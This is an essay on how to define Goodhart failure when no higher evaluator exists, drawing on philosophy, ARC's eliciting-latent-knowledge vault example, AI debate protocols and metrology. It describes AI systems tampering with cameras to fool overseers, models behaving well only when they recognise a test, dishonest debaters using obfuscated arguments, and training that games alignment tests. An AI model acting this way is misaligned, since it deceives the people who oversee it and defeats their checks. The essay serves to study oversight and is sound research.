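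Peirce thought that a belief was false if further investigation would have overturned it, even if people went on believing it for as long as humanity exists. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he had also distinguished scientific investigation from settling opinion by authority. If the freelancers agreed partly because they had all seen GPT-4's answer, their agreement was closer to opinion settled by authority.

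This argument is strongest for questions with checkable answers. A mistake in a calculation eventually conflicts with something else, and anyone who looks can find the conflict, whatever they believed at first. This is how the physics specialists came to accept that GPT-6 Astra was right and their own solutions were wrong. Something similar may explain why professional translators agreed so closely on which systems were best, since the original text limits what a correct translation can say.

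It is less clear what would lead people to agree on questions of value. The psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a reply must state that it comes from an AI might change their minds if they learned how often users mistake a chatbot for a therapist. That part of their dispute is factual, and investigation could settle it. But they might agree on every fact and still disagree about how much warmth to give up for a clearer warning. If further inquiry would never settle that question, on Peirce's account it has no true answer. Steiner reached a similar conclusion about human values from a different argument.

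Peirce's account would again make the definition of Goodhart failure depend on an evaluator that nobody can consult, this time an idealised one. It therefore suits the relative definition less well than its explanation of truth through investigators' verdicts might suggest.

A developer can still learn something from how people came to agree. Agreement on the speed of light is convincing because the measurements used different methods and initially gave different results. Agreement among raters who started from the same model's answer is much weaker evidence. The COVID-19 trial was better designed in this respect because it recruited people with opposing views. After the debates, those with mainstream views were right 71.1 per cent of the time and the sceptics 69.0 per cent, and each group had gained about seven points. If their errors were independent, a person from one group would agree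 with a person from the other about 58 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent before the debates.

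## What happens when no higher evaluator exists?

A developer can check a doubtful evaluator against a stronger one only as long as a stronger one exists. In the Reddit experiment, the labelers checked the reward model and the researchers checked the labelers, but nobody checked the researchers. The relative definition has a problem with whoever comes last in such a chain:

1. Optimising against an evaluator has failed only if its score diverges from a stronger evaluator's.
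2. There are finitely many evaluators, and going from weaker to stronger never leads back to the start, so the chain ends with a top evaluator.
3. Nothing stronger exists for the top evaluator's score to diverge from.
4. Optimising against the top evaluator therefore can't fail.

An evaluator can probably be wrong even when no higher evaluator exists, because people have often treated an evaluator as final and later found it mistaken. For example, after GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them, the physicists who wrote the problems for *TheoPhysEval* concluded that some of their solutions had been wrong from the start.

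One can accept the conclusion anyway, imagine an evaluator stronger than any real one, allow for facts that no evaluator's verdict settles, or deny that there is a strongest evaluator.

### Correct by definition

Those who accept the conclusion can draw on operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). He argued that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which we measure it. Length, for example, is whatever we get by laying a ruler along an object in the prescribed way. Similarly, the quality of a summary could mean just the score that a certain panel gives it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated their gold model's score as the definition of quality for the purposes of an experiment.

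No higher court can review the US Supreme Court's rulings, but the Court sometimes overturns them itself. In 2003 it rejected a 1986 decision that had upheld a law against gay sex, and said that the decision "was not correct when it was decided". That statement would make no sense if the Court's verdicts were correct by definition, as Justice Robert Jackson seemed to suggest in 1953 when he wrote that the justices were "infallible only because we are final".

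The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference with a game. A scorer's ruling may be final, but the scorer is still trying to apply the scoring rule, and the players can see when a ruling is wrong. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer decides, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

Ludwig Wittgenstein made a related point about a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. The diarist has nothing to check the entries against, so "whatever is going to seem right to me is right". Wittgenstein concluded that we can't talk about "right" in such a case. Similarly, if the top evaluator is correct by definition, "the answers improved" means only that the evaluator gave them higher scores.

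Operationalism also weakens comparisons between evaluators lower in the chain. Bridgman accepted that two ways of measuring length give two concepts of length. By the same reasoning, a hurried panel and a careful panel measure different things, so the careful panel can't correct the hurried one. But the relative definition needs the stronger evaluator to be a better judge of the same thing. An experimenter can still stipulate that a gold model is correct to study how proxies fail to copy it, as long as nobody mistakes the stipulation for a discovery about what makes an answer good.

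### An evaluator nobody can consult

The specialists' undiscovered mistakes still seem like mistakes because we can imagine someone more careful finding them. Some philosophers have built definitions on this idea. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal stake or attachments, and is consistent. John Rawls's reflective equilibrium starts from real people instead. They revise their general principles and some of their judgements about particular cases until the two agree.

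Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an ideal evaluator closer to the experiments. A person answers a question after putting smaller questions to copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same, so no single person has to understand the whole problem. If everyone asks ten questions and the tree of copies has six levels below the first person, it contains 1,111,111 people. An hour of thought from each would amount to about 127 years of continuous thought.

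If failure means divergence from an evaluator like this, it makes sense to say that even the best real evaluator can fail. But the copies in Christiano's tree all have the same blind spots. If the person tends to trust fluent explanations, so does every copy. Dividing a problem among them reduces mistakes caused by lack of time, but not errors they share.

Ideal evaluators may also disagree. Richard Brandt objected that two observers could meet all the conditions of Firth's theory and still react differently to the same act. Rawls did not claim that everyone would reach the same equilibrium. The evidence on real people is mixed, since more time and care lead them to agree on some questions but leave them divided on others. If ideal evaluators disagreed, one could call a failure definite only when all of them recognize it, and accept that many cases would be indeterminate.

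Choosing how to idealise the evaluator is harder. More time can help a grader notice a false claim, but it can also tire the grader, and a long discussion can push a like-minded group towards an extreme. A defender would want to count noticing the false claim as an improvement, and the fatigue and the drift to an extreme as corruption. That requires a standard for good judgement, which the ideal evaluator was supposed to provide.

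### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which the top evaluator is wrong, and we can see this without a theory of ideal judgement. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and another searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to a person. Some of those actions protect the diamond, but others tamper with the cameras so that the diamond seems to be there after a thief has taken it.

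The person watching the footage is the proxy evaluator. The owner could add a sensor left out of the search, such as a scale under the diamond, and use it as the reference. If the diamond disappears while the cameras still show it, the scale reading will diverge from the footage. But a thief could also leave a stone of the same weight. If the tampering defeats every sensor the owner has or could install, all the evaluators agree, and there is no failure under the relative definition even though the diamond is gone.

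The most natural response is that there is a fact about where the diamond is, even if no one could discover it. This rejects the first premise and brings back the true objective, at least for questions like this one. Such a fact gives the owner a reason to look for a new kind of check, as ARC did in its research, though critics might call the fact irrelevant because, by assumption, it never changes the result of any check.

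To predict what the tampered cameras will show, the AI has to represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked how to train it to report what it knows. Rewarding correct answers to questions whose answers people know does not ensure this, because an AI that reports what happened and one that reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage give the same answers to those questions. Their answers differ only when the footage would deceive the person, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct label.

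ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (short for "eliciting latent knowledge") proposes examining how the AI reaches its prediction. Normally, the image of the diamond stays the same because the cameras keep picking up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. ARC suggests finding the normal explanation in cases without tampering, then testing whether it still applies in a new case.

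This kind of check needs a set of cases in which the diamond really stayed in place, so even though the owner doesn't need a better camera, they have to trust some evaluator for the easy cases. The check also needs a precise account of what counts as an explanation, which ARC did not yet have.

In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Charlie Steiner, who proposed Relative Goodhart, questioned how far the example extends. He argued that whether something is "the same diamond" depends partly on how people think about diamonds, not only on the stone. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, replied to similar worries that the project concerns questions with unambiguous answers. The AI should answer as a person would if the sensors were working as intended, which doesn't require long reflection. A person with working sensors is a modest kind of ideal evaluator, and convergence is much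 less of a problem here because such people would nearly always agree about whether the vault is empty.

Steiner's worry begins to matter with a perfect replica. ARC still counts swapping in an atom-for-atom copy as theft, because the copy would appear on camera for something other than the normal reason. An owner who inherited the diamond from a grandmother would probably agree, but a dealer who planned to sell it might not care, and no fact about the stone could show which of them was right. Much of what people want from AI outputs, such as a kind reply or a good summary, is more like the owner's reason for wanting the diamond than like the diamond's location.

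### Failures nobody can detect

People who say that a failure is undetectable may mean at least three things:

- **No present evaluator detects it.** The errors in the physicists' solutions were like this until somebody recalculated the answers.
- **No feasible evaluator could detect it.** Finding it would take more time, computing power or access than anyone will ever have.
- **No possible evaluator could detect it,** whatever its resources.

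The vault can illustrate either of the first two. One commenter on ARC's announcement put the feasibility problem strongly, saying it was easy to construct cases where the diamond's fate is unambiguous and yet "no sequence of actions a human could take" would reveal it. Ramana Kumar, another commenter, doubted that the diamond's fate could be separated so cleanly from what human actions can reveal. If tiny machines are filtering what people see, one possible observation is to disable the machines and look again. Kumar added that some observations may be unavailable because nobody can carry out the necessary intervention. A failure that can't be detected with one set of permitted actions may therefore be detectable with a larger set.

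The relative definition can handle the first kind by counting evaluators that people could consult but haven't. To handle the second, it has to count evaluators that nobody could ever build or consult. Someone who accepts such evaluators might claim that every failure is detectable by some possible evaluator, even if no real one ever detects it.

An argument from logic causes trouble for this claim. Alonzo Church sketched it in an anonymous referee's report in 1945, and Frederic Fitch published a version in 1963. Its target is the principle that every truth can be known. Suppose that a model's 17th answer is wrong and that nobody ever finds out. Then this statement is true:

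"Answer 17 is wrong, and nobody ever knows that it is wrong."

According to the principle, somebody could know this. That person would have to know the first half, that answer 17 is wrong. But then the second half, that nobody ever knows it is wrong, would be false, and nobody can know something false. So nobody can know the whole statement, even though it is true. The principle can hold only if no statement of this kind is ever true, which means that every error is known to somebody at some time. That is far stronger than the claim that people could find any error if they looked.

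A defender can restrict the principle to simple statements, such as "answer 17 is wrong". The argument doesn't refute the restricted version, because somebody could have checked answer 17. They would then have noticed the error, and the troublesome statement would have been false.

However, the restriction excludes errors that everyone misses, which are also failures of oversight and which developers care about. People can know that such errors exist. If experts check a random 1,000 of a million answers and find 20 wrong, they can estimate that about 20,000 of the others are wrong too. But nobody can identify a particular error that will never be found, because identifying it would mean finding it.

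An ideal evaluator could still know about these errors if it judged the world from outside, as a reader can know that no character in a novel ever notices a certain mistake. There is no contradiction, because the reader isn't a character. But nobody inside the world could consult such an evaluator, even with unlimited resources.

### Evaluators that check one another

Evaluators may not form the chain from weaker to stronger that the second premise assumed. Astra's answers led specialists to find errors in several of their own solutions, but on one of the 50 problems the specialist's solution held up and Astra's answer was wrong. Each could correct the other without being the stronger evaluator on every problem.

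Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors have to repair at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but can never put the ship in dry dock. In the same way, developers could use tests to check maintainers, maintainers to check tests, and a language model to look for cases that both missed. Failure would be divergence from what the evaluators settle on after correcting one another. This describes good practice fairly well and explains how people can correct an evaluator that everyone regarded as final.

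The main weakness of relying on agreement among evaluators is that they can share errors. Wittgenstein described a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. In the vault example, several cameras showing the diamond from different angles would normally be good evidence that it is there, so a competent thief would make all the false images match. Agreement is stronger evidence when the evaluators work differently, but then each tends to cover a different part of what people want.

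Developers also need a way to decide which evaluator to trust when two in a group disagree. If they drop any test that conflicts with all the others, the remaining evaluators will agree more without becoming more accurate. Once the whole group agrees, it becomes the top evaluator, and the original argument applies to it. Anyone defending the definition then has to accept the group's final verdict as correct, imagine a better group, or admit that there is a fact the group could have missed.

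### Raising the top with debate

Developers can make the problem less pressing by extending what their best evaluator can judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing this through debate between two AI models, with a human judge's decision as the training reward. In trials with people, debate has sometimes improved their accuracy, but the theory concerns what the best possible debate could achieve.

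*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a library (a collection of ready-made code). The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that a different version is installed. The judge then only has to check the version number, without understanding the whole change.

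The same narrowing works on a long calculation. Suppose one model presents a calculation with about a million steps, and the other has found a wrong step. The second model says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, one step is left for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle far harder questions by judging a debate than by reading one side's proof. For example, a full proof that White can force a win from some chess position has to answer every possible reply by Black, whereas in a debate the two sides play out one line.

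The critic has to locate the error, though. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this with "obfuscated arguments". Suppose a model claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The model divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But to find out which one, the critic would have to find a factor, and no efficient way to do that is known for ordinary computers. If it guesses, it will probably pick a true claim and lose. Barnes found that such arguments also arose in experiments with human debaters, without anyone setting out to construct them.

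Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the error:

1. The prover states an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the claims.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

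The prover earns a reward for correctly saying whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the reward depends on the size of the error. The estimator loses the same amount. In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so it will most likely pick a true claim, where the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

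A prover with a sound argument must be able to win too, even if the estimator assigns unreasonably low probabilities to everything. Later rounds carry larger rewards, and in the last round a person's judgement replaces the estimator's, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses if its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

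For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we conclude that most studies support it. Flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so a 25 per cent chance of error in each favourable study could make the conclusion certain to fail. This argument has a ρ of 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right is much more fragile. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and no two would be wrong together, one step is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100.

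An honest prover that has a stable argument and knows the answers to all the smaller claims is guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, while the reward for the last round, which a person judges, is at most 1. If the prover's average reward stays below the guaranteed minimum, developers can tell that training hasn't worked, even if they can't say which answers are wrong.

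The method rejects some true conclusions because their only efficient arguments are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, since the rules can't distinguish those arguments from false ones. The computing bound also grows very fast with the number of smaller claims at each level. One factor in it is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten. An earlier version of the theory defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who found and fixed the error are coauthors on the July 2026 version.

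Debate can strengthen the top evaluator, but it still needs one. The proofs treat people's verdicts on the final small claims as the truth. If judges consistently favour a small claim that is plausible but false, the rules will reward whichever model makes it.

### When the top evaluator has doubts

The problem already arises when companies assess whether their most capable models are safe. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considers whether its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It argues that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to pervade its models' behaviour. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on tests of the current ones. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that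 behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and still be misaligned.

Claude reviewed the assessment, and METR reviewed it from outside the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the success of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would have detected a higher risk.

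METR was in a weaker position than an ideal outside judge. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. METR (2026) had already raised this doubt in its March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, where it disagreed mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, partly because a model might notice that it was being tested.

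A reviewer can doubt a passing test result without a stronger evaluator to consult. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes the tests. If the tests catch 90 per cent of misaligned models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If they catch only 30 per cent, a pass lowers it to about 7 per cent. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by training models to misbehave and seeing how many the tests detect. This measures how well the tests find problems somebody thought to plant, but the rate could be much lower for problems nobody has imagined.

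Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. If it has, optimisation has raised the scores, and no stronger evaluator exists to show a fall. Someone who treats the best available tests as correct by definition would have to conclude that the models had become better aligned, and could not state Cotra's worry that they hadn't.

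## How does the science of measurement manage without a known true value?

Anyone who measures a length faces a version of the same problem. They can't compare the result with the true length, because people learn about lengths only by measuring them. Metrology, the science of measurement, has still produced results that agree to many decimal places. Metrologists disagree about whether those results depend on a true value existing.

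### From errors to uncertainties

On the traditional account, called the error approach, a quantity has one true value, and each reading equals that value plus an error. In *The Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainties and its Epistemological Ramifications*, de Courtenay and Grégis (2017) illustrate this with an end gauge, a metal block that serves as a standard of length. A technician measures a new gauge by comparing it with one of known length and adding the difference. Many small disturbances make repeated comparisons vary slightly, and averaging the results reduces these random errors.

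Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error, because the error affects every reading in the same way. A 100-millimetre steel gauge that is 2°C too warm is about 2.3 micrometres too long, and a thousand readings would all include the extra length. To find the error, a technician needs outside information, such as the temperature and the rate at which steel expands, or a result from a different set-up.

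Under the error approach, nobody can calculate an error exactly without knowing the true value. Laboratories also had no agreed way to combine random and systematic errors. In 1977 the international committee responsible for metrology asked for a common method, which led to the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* in 1993.

The Guide defines uncertainty as a parameter that characterises "the dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand", the quantity someone intends to measure. Uncertainty therefore describes the spread of values that are still reasonable after the measurement. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is measurement uncertainty?* that this definition avoids any explicit mention of a true value.

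To calculate the uncertainty, the technician lists everything that could have affected the result and estimates a standard deviation for each item. Metrologists call this list an uncertainty budget. Suppose the variation between readings contributes 0.3 micrometres, the standard gauge 0.4 and the temperature correction 1.2. If these are independent, the total is

√(0.3² + 0.4² + 1.2²) = 1.3 micrometres

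Taking more readings could remove only the first item, which would lower the total to about 1.26.

### When several values fit the definition

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the Guide and a companion, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. In a note to its entry on *true quantity value*, the Vocabulary contrasts the error approach with an "uncertainty approach". Under the uncertainty approach, a set of true values may fit the definition of a quantity, because no definition is complete. Nobody can know this set exactly either, because the model behind a measurement may be wrong or someone may have made a mistake.

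The speed of sound in a room is about 342 metres per second at 18°C and 344 at 22°C, so if the definition mentions only "room temperature", any value in that range fits. A more detailed definition can narrow the range, but better instruments can't. The Guide's example specifies the air's composition and pressure, and a temperature of 273.15 kelvin. If that includes any temperature within 0.005 kelvin of the stated value, the speed can still vary by about 0.003 metres per second either way. Metrologists call this remaining spread definitional uncertainty.

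Disagreements between physicians who grade an AI's answer without knowing enough about the patient are similar, because the question leaves room for several verdicts.

The Vocabulary treats fundamental constants as an exception, each with a single true value. It also allows metrologists to treat a value as "essentially unique" when the definitional uncertainty is negligible. The same note mentions approaches that drop true values and judge results by their compatibility with one another. These approaches come closest to the relative definition of Goodhart failure.

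### The top of the chain

Calibration links an instrument's readings to a better standard. A workshop might calibrate its calipers against gauge blocks, which a national laboratory has calibrated with a laser. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes traceability as an unbroken chain of such calibrations leading to recognised standards, with an uncertainty assigned at each stage. An instrument's total uncertainty combines its own with that of everything above it in the chain. The chain ends at a primary standard, which metrologists establish without calibrating it against another standard of the same quantity.

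From 1889 to 2019, the top standard of mass was a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris. Its mass was one kilogram by definition, so it couldn't be wrong, much like the gold reward model in an overoptimization experiment. Around 1990, metrologists found that its official copies had typically gained about 50 micrograms relative to it over a century. By definition the copies had become heavier, but physically the cylinder might equally have become lighter, and handling and contamination could affect any of them. Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant.

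The comparison couldn't show which object had changed, but it gave metrologists a reason to doubt a standard that was correct by definition, even though they had no better kilogram to check it against.

### Checking a clock without a better clock

The second is the duration of 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium atom. The definition refers to an atom at rest at absolute zero, a condition no laboratory can produce. In a real clock, the atoms' motion, collisions, stray magnetic fields and heat radiation all shift their frequency.

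*NIST Primary Frequency Standards and the Realization of the SI Second* (Lombardi, Heavner and Jefferts, 2007) describes how physicists at NIST, the US standards institute, estimate how much each of these effects shifts the clock's frequency and then correct for it. The uncertainty of these corrections limits the clock's accuracy. By 2007 NIST's best caesium clock was accurate to 4 parts in 10¹⁶, or about one second in 80 million years. The physicists could work out that figure without a more accurate clock because they understood what disturbs a caesium atom.

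They might still have overlooked something, so laboratories also compare their clocks. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, describes these comparisons as tests of whether the uncertainties ascribed to different atomic clocks are mutually compatible. In other work, which Teller, in *Measurement Accuracy Realism*, quotes, Tal gives two conditions for accepting the uncertainties from a set of sufficiently different measuring processes:

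- the results differ by no more than the stated uncertainties allow
- those uncertainties come from appropriate models of how each process works.

Each condition makes it harder to cheat on the other. A laboratory could make its clock agree with every other clock by claiming an enormous uncertainty, but it would have to justify that figure with a model. It could also present a detailed model with a tiny uncertainty, but a comparison with other clocks might expose an effect that the model left out. If two laboratories each claim an uncertainty of 4 parts in 10¹⁶ and their clocks differ by 30 parts in 10¹⁶, at least one uncertainty budget is almost certainly incomplete.

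Scientists can find a fault in even the best clock by comparing it with an equally good one or by modeling it better. This counts against the argument that nothing can show a top evaluator to be wrong. Agreement between clocks still can't rule out an effect that shifts them all alike, which is why Tal requires sufficiently different processes.

The standard for the second has been replaced in this way. The second was once a fraction of the average solar day, so the Earth's rotation was the standard for clocks. The official definition switched to the Earth's orbit in 1956 and to caesium in 1967. Timekeepers have since added 27 leap seconds to keep official time close to the Earth's rotation. According to 罗's Xinhua report *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒* (2026), an international conference decided in October to stop adjusting for leap seconds from May 2027 and to let the gap grow to as much as an hour. The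 conference also discussed redefining the second in the future.

### Thermometers before there was a standard

The first people to build thermometers had no theory of heat as developed as the theory of the atom that clockmakers can rely on. To find out whether mercury expands evenly with temperature, they would have needed a thermometer they already trusted. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people chose one as the standard.

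The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang argues that they had better grounds for the choice than Mach's view suggests. As Tal summarises Chang's account, people began with a rough sense of hot and cold. They built simple instruments that agreed with this sense in clear cases, then used the instruments to correct it. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water, but an instrument gives the same reading in both cases. More stable instruments allowed better theories, which led to better instruments. Chang calls each round an epistemic iteration.

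In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested which thermometers gave reproducible results. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. So Regnault could prefer air thermometers without knowing the true temperature. But reproducibility alone isn't enough, since thermometers all stuck at 20 degrees would agree perfectly.

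Chang's history also suggests how a stronger evaluator can emerge from a weaker one. People first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with touch, and later trusted them over touch. Similarly, a developer could start with people's verdicts on clear cases, use them to build a better evaluator, and then use that evaluator to correct people's verdicts on harder cases. The developer would need some sign that the corrections were improvements, such as greater stability, which thermometers offered over touch.

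### When do two results agree?

Two measurements rarely give the same number, so metrologists need a rule for deciding whether a difference matters. IUPAC's chemistry glossary entry *metrological compatibility of measurement results* defines two results as compatible if they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of their difference. Many laboratories use a multiple of two.

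Suppose two laboratories measure the same rod as 10.03 and 10.08 millimetres, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.02. If r is the correlation between their errors, the standard uncertainty of the difference is

√(0.02² + 0.02² − 2r × 0.02 × 0.02)

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty of the difference | Difference divided by its uncertainty | Compatible at two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 1.8 | Yes |
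| 0.5 | 0.020 | 2.5 | No |

The laboratories' errors might be correlated because both used the same standard gauge. An error in that gauge shifts both readings together and cancels out of the difference between them. It therefore can't explain the gap of 0.05, which becomes harder to attribute to chance.

When results are incompatible, someone may have underestimated an uncertainty or made a mistake, or the rod may have changed between the measurements. The test doesn't identify which, and it can't detect a shared error. If the common gauge makes both readings 0.05 too high, their difference and the test result stay the same.

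The calculation is also useful for comparing AI evaluators. Two judges' average scores on the same answers are usually positively correlated, because some answers are better than others. A researcher who treats the averages as independent will overstate the uncertainty in the difference between them and may miss a real divergence.

### The dispute over doubt

The JCGM's new introduction to the Guide, published in 2023, describes measurement uncertainty as the "doubt about the true value of the measurand" that remains after measurement. *Measurement uncertainty redefined* (Possolo, 2025) traces the wording to Possolo's 2015 guide for NIST and to a similar description from 1999. Metrologists then had to decide whether to adopt the description in the next edition of the Vocabulary. The version they considered omitted the word "true", which supporters of that version regarded as redundant.

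Mari and colleagues, who belong to the working group for the Vocabulary, object to three changes in the new definition of uncertainty. First, it describes uncertainty as doubt, which is a state of mind, although laboratories work with standard deviations. Mari and colleagues ask whether any metrologist would want to write an uncertainty budget as a list of doubts. Second, the definition concerns a true value, which is generally unknown, instead of the known measured values. Third, by referring to "the" true value, it assumes there is only one, although most everyday quantities have some definitional uncertainty.

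Walter Bich, who leads the group responsible for the Guide, defended the proposal in a presentation, *Measurement uncertainty* (Bich, 2025). He separates the doubt from the numbers that express it, so laboratories would keep calculating the same standard deviations. He also argues that a true value is a key element of estimation theory, the statistics of inferring unknown quantities from data, and that in some cases people can know the value exactly. When a quantity varies, one can measure its distribution. For example, a glass of water may have no single temperature, but one could measure its average temperature and the spread around it.

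This answer works well for the glass of water, where it is clear what to average, but it helps less when people disagree about which quantity they want. Mari and colleagues want a definition that people can use whether or not they believe in true values, though they don't deny that true values exist.

The working groups couldn't agree on the definition. According to the minutes in JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), about 450 people answered a poll at a webinar in July 2025. Two-thirds favoured the new definition, but half wanted more justification for it, so some evidently did both. The draft of the new Vocabulary kept the old definition and went to a vote between April and July 2026. The JCGM had decided to leave any substantive objections for a later edition.

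ISO/IEC's draft *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* now defines error and accuracy in terms of reference values, and counts true values as one kind of reference value. According to its introduction, this accommodates different views about true values. A definition of Goodhart failure could do the same by comparing a proxy with a stated reference and leaving open whether that reference is the true objective or another evaluator.

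### What are metrologists trying to get right?

Realists think that measurement estimates something that exists independently of anyone measuring it. Their strongest argument is that corrections, such as allowing for the expansion of a warm gauge, seem to move a result closer to something. If uncertainty expressed only what a careful person believes, it would be hard to explain how a careful person's result could be wrong. *Error or Uncertainty?*, a page from the German research institute KIT, questions whether anyone can quantify uncertainty without referring to the true value. The Guide's definition raises the same question because it refers to values that people could "reasonably" attribute to a quantity, and a natural reading of "reasonably" is "with a fair chance of being true".

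De Courtenay and Grégis defend the concept of a true value without claiming that anyone can compare a result with it. They treat the true value as a "regulative idea", a shared target that gives people a reason to correct their own results and criticise one another's. The accuracy of a result then depends on how reliable the correction process is.

Teller's objection to realism is that our words fail to pick out any one exact quantity, though Teller doesn't deny that nature may contain such quantities. Someone who asks for the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House at 8 p.m., for example, hasn't said whether to include the vestibule, whether the doors are open or whether there is an audience. Even within the auditorium, the speed varies with the temperature. Units have the same problem, because the definition of the second describes an idealised atom that doesn't exist.

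Teller argues that a realist can't avoid this problem by saying that the words pick out a range of values, because nothing fixes the exact ends of the range either. This also causes trouble for defining Goodhart failure by a set of admissible evaluators, because the boundary of that set may be as unclear as the auditorium's.

Teller thinks metrologists can keep talking about accuracy. When well-understood instruments agree within their stated uncertainties, metrologists can safely proceed as if there were a true value, even though this is an idealisation. Mari and Giordani reach a related position in *Modeling measurement*, using a sheet of paper as an example. If we model the sheet as a perfect rectangle of 210 by 297 millimetres, its area is exactly 62,370 square millimetres. That value is true of the model, and the uncertainty has to include how far the real sheet departs from a rectangle.

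An experiment with a gold reward model may only be able to establish what is true in a simplified world where the gold score equals quality. Someone still has to estimate how far that world differs from the real one. Comparing clocks tests this kind of estimate, but the gold score can't.

### What carries over to AI evaluation?

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology". Some of metrology's practices would be easy to adopt, starting with stating what a score is meant to measure. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting language-model judges, draws on measurement theory from the social sciences and treats a judge's scores as valid if people can meaningfully interpret them in terms of a clearly specified concept. If the concept is specified only as "helpfulness", people will interpret the same score in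 different ways.

Researchers could also publish uncertainty budgets. Suppose a model's win rate, as scored by a judge, falls by 8 percentage points during training, with a standard uncertainty of 3 points from the choice of questions. The fall is 2.7 times its uncertainty, which looks like good evidence of overoptimization. But if rewording the judge's instructions typically changes the measured fall by 4 points, the combined uncertainty is 5 points and the ratio is only 1.6. Error bars based only on the number of questions would leave out the uncertainty from the wording.

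Such a budget would be much less trustworthy than a clock's, because researchers have no tested theory of how judges go wrong and so can't tell which errors the budget leaves out. Physicists can calculate how heat radiation shifts a caesium clock, then check the result by changing the temperature. Researchers can measure a language-model judge's preference for longer answers, but that preference may reverse when they change the instructions, as it did for the panel of frontier models depending on whether they had a rubric.

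What the judges measure is also harder to define than temperature. Tal discusses a similar problem with well-being questionnaires, where researchers have to ask whether they are measuring the right thing. Tal doubts that repeated refinement can settle this as it did for temperature, because ethical considerations also matter and depend on the context. Physicists could choose air over mercury for thermometers by comparing how reproducible the readings were. But a developer who defined a kind reply as whatever judges score most consistently might leave out much of what people mean by kindness.

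The greatest difference is that training changes the outputs in response to the judge, whereas a steel gauge doesn't change shape in response to the instrument measuring it. Metrologists do face this problem when people design a product to pass a test. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. The instruments could measure the exhaust correctly in the laboratory and still understate how much the cars polluted on the road.

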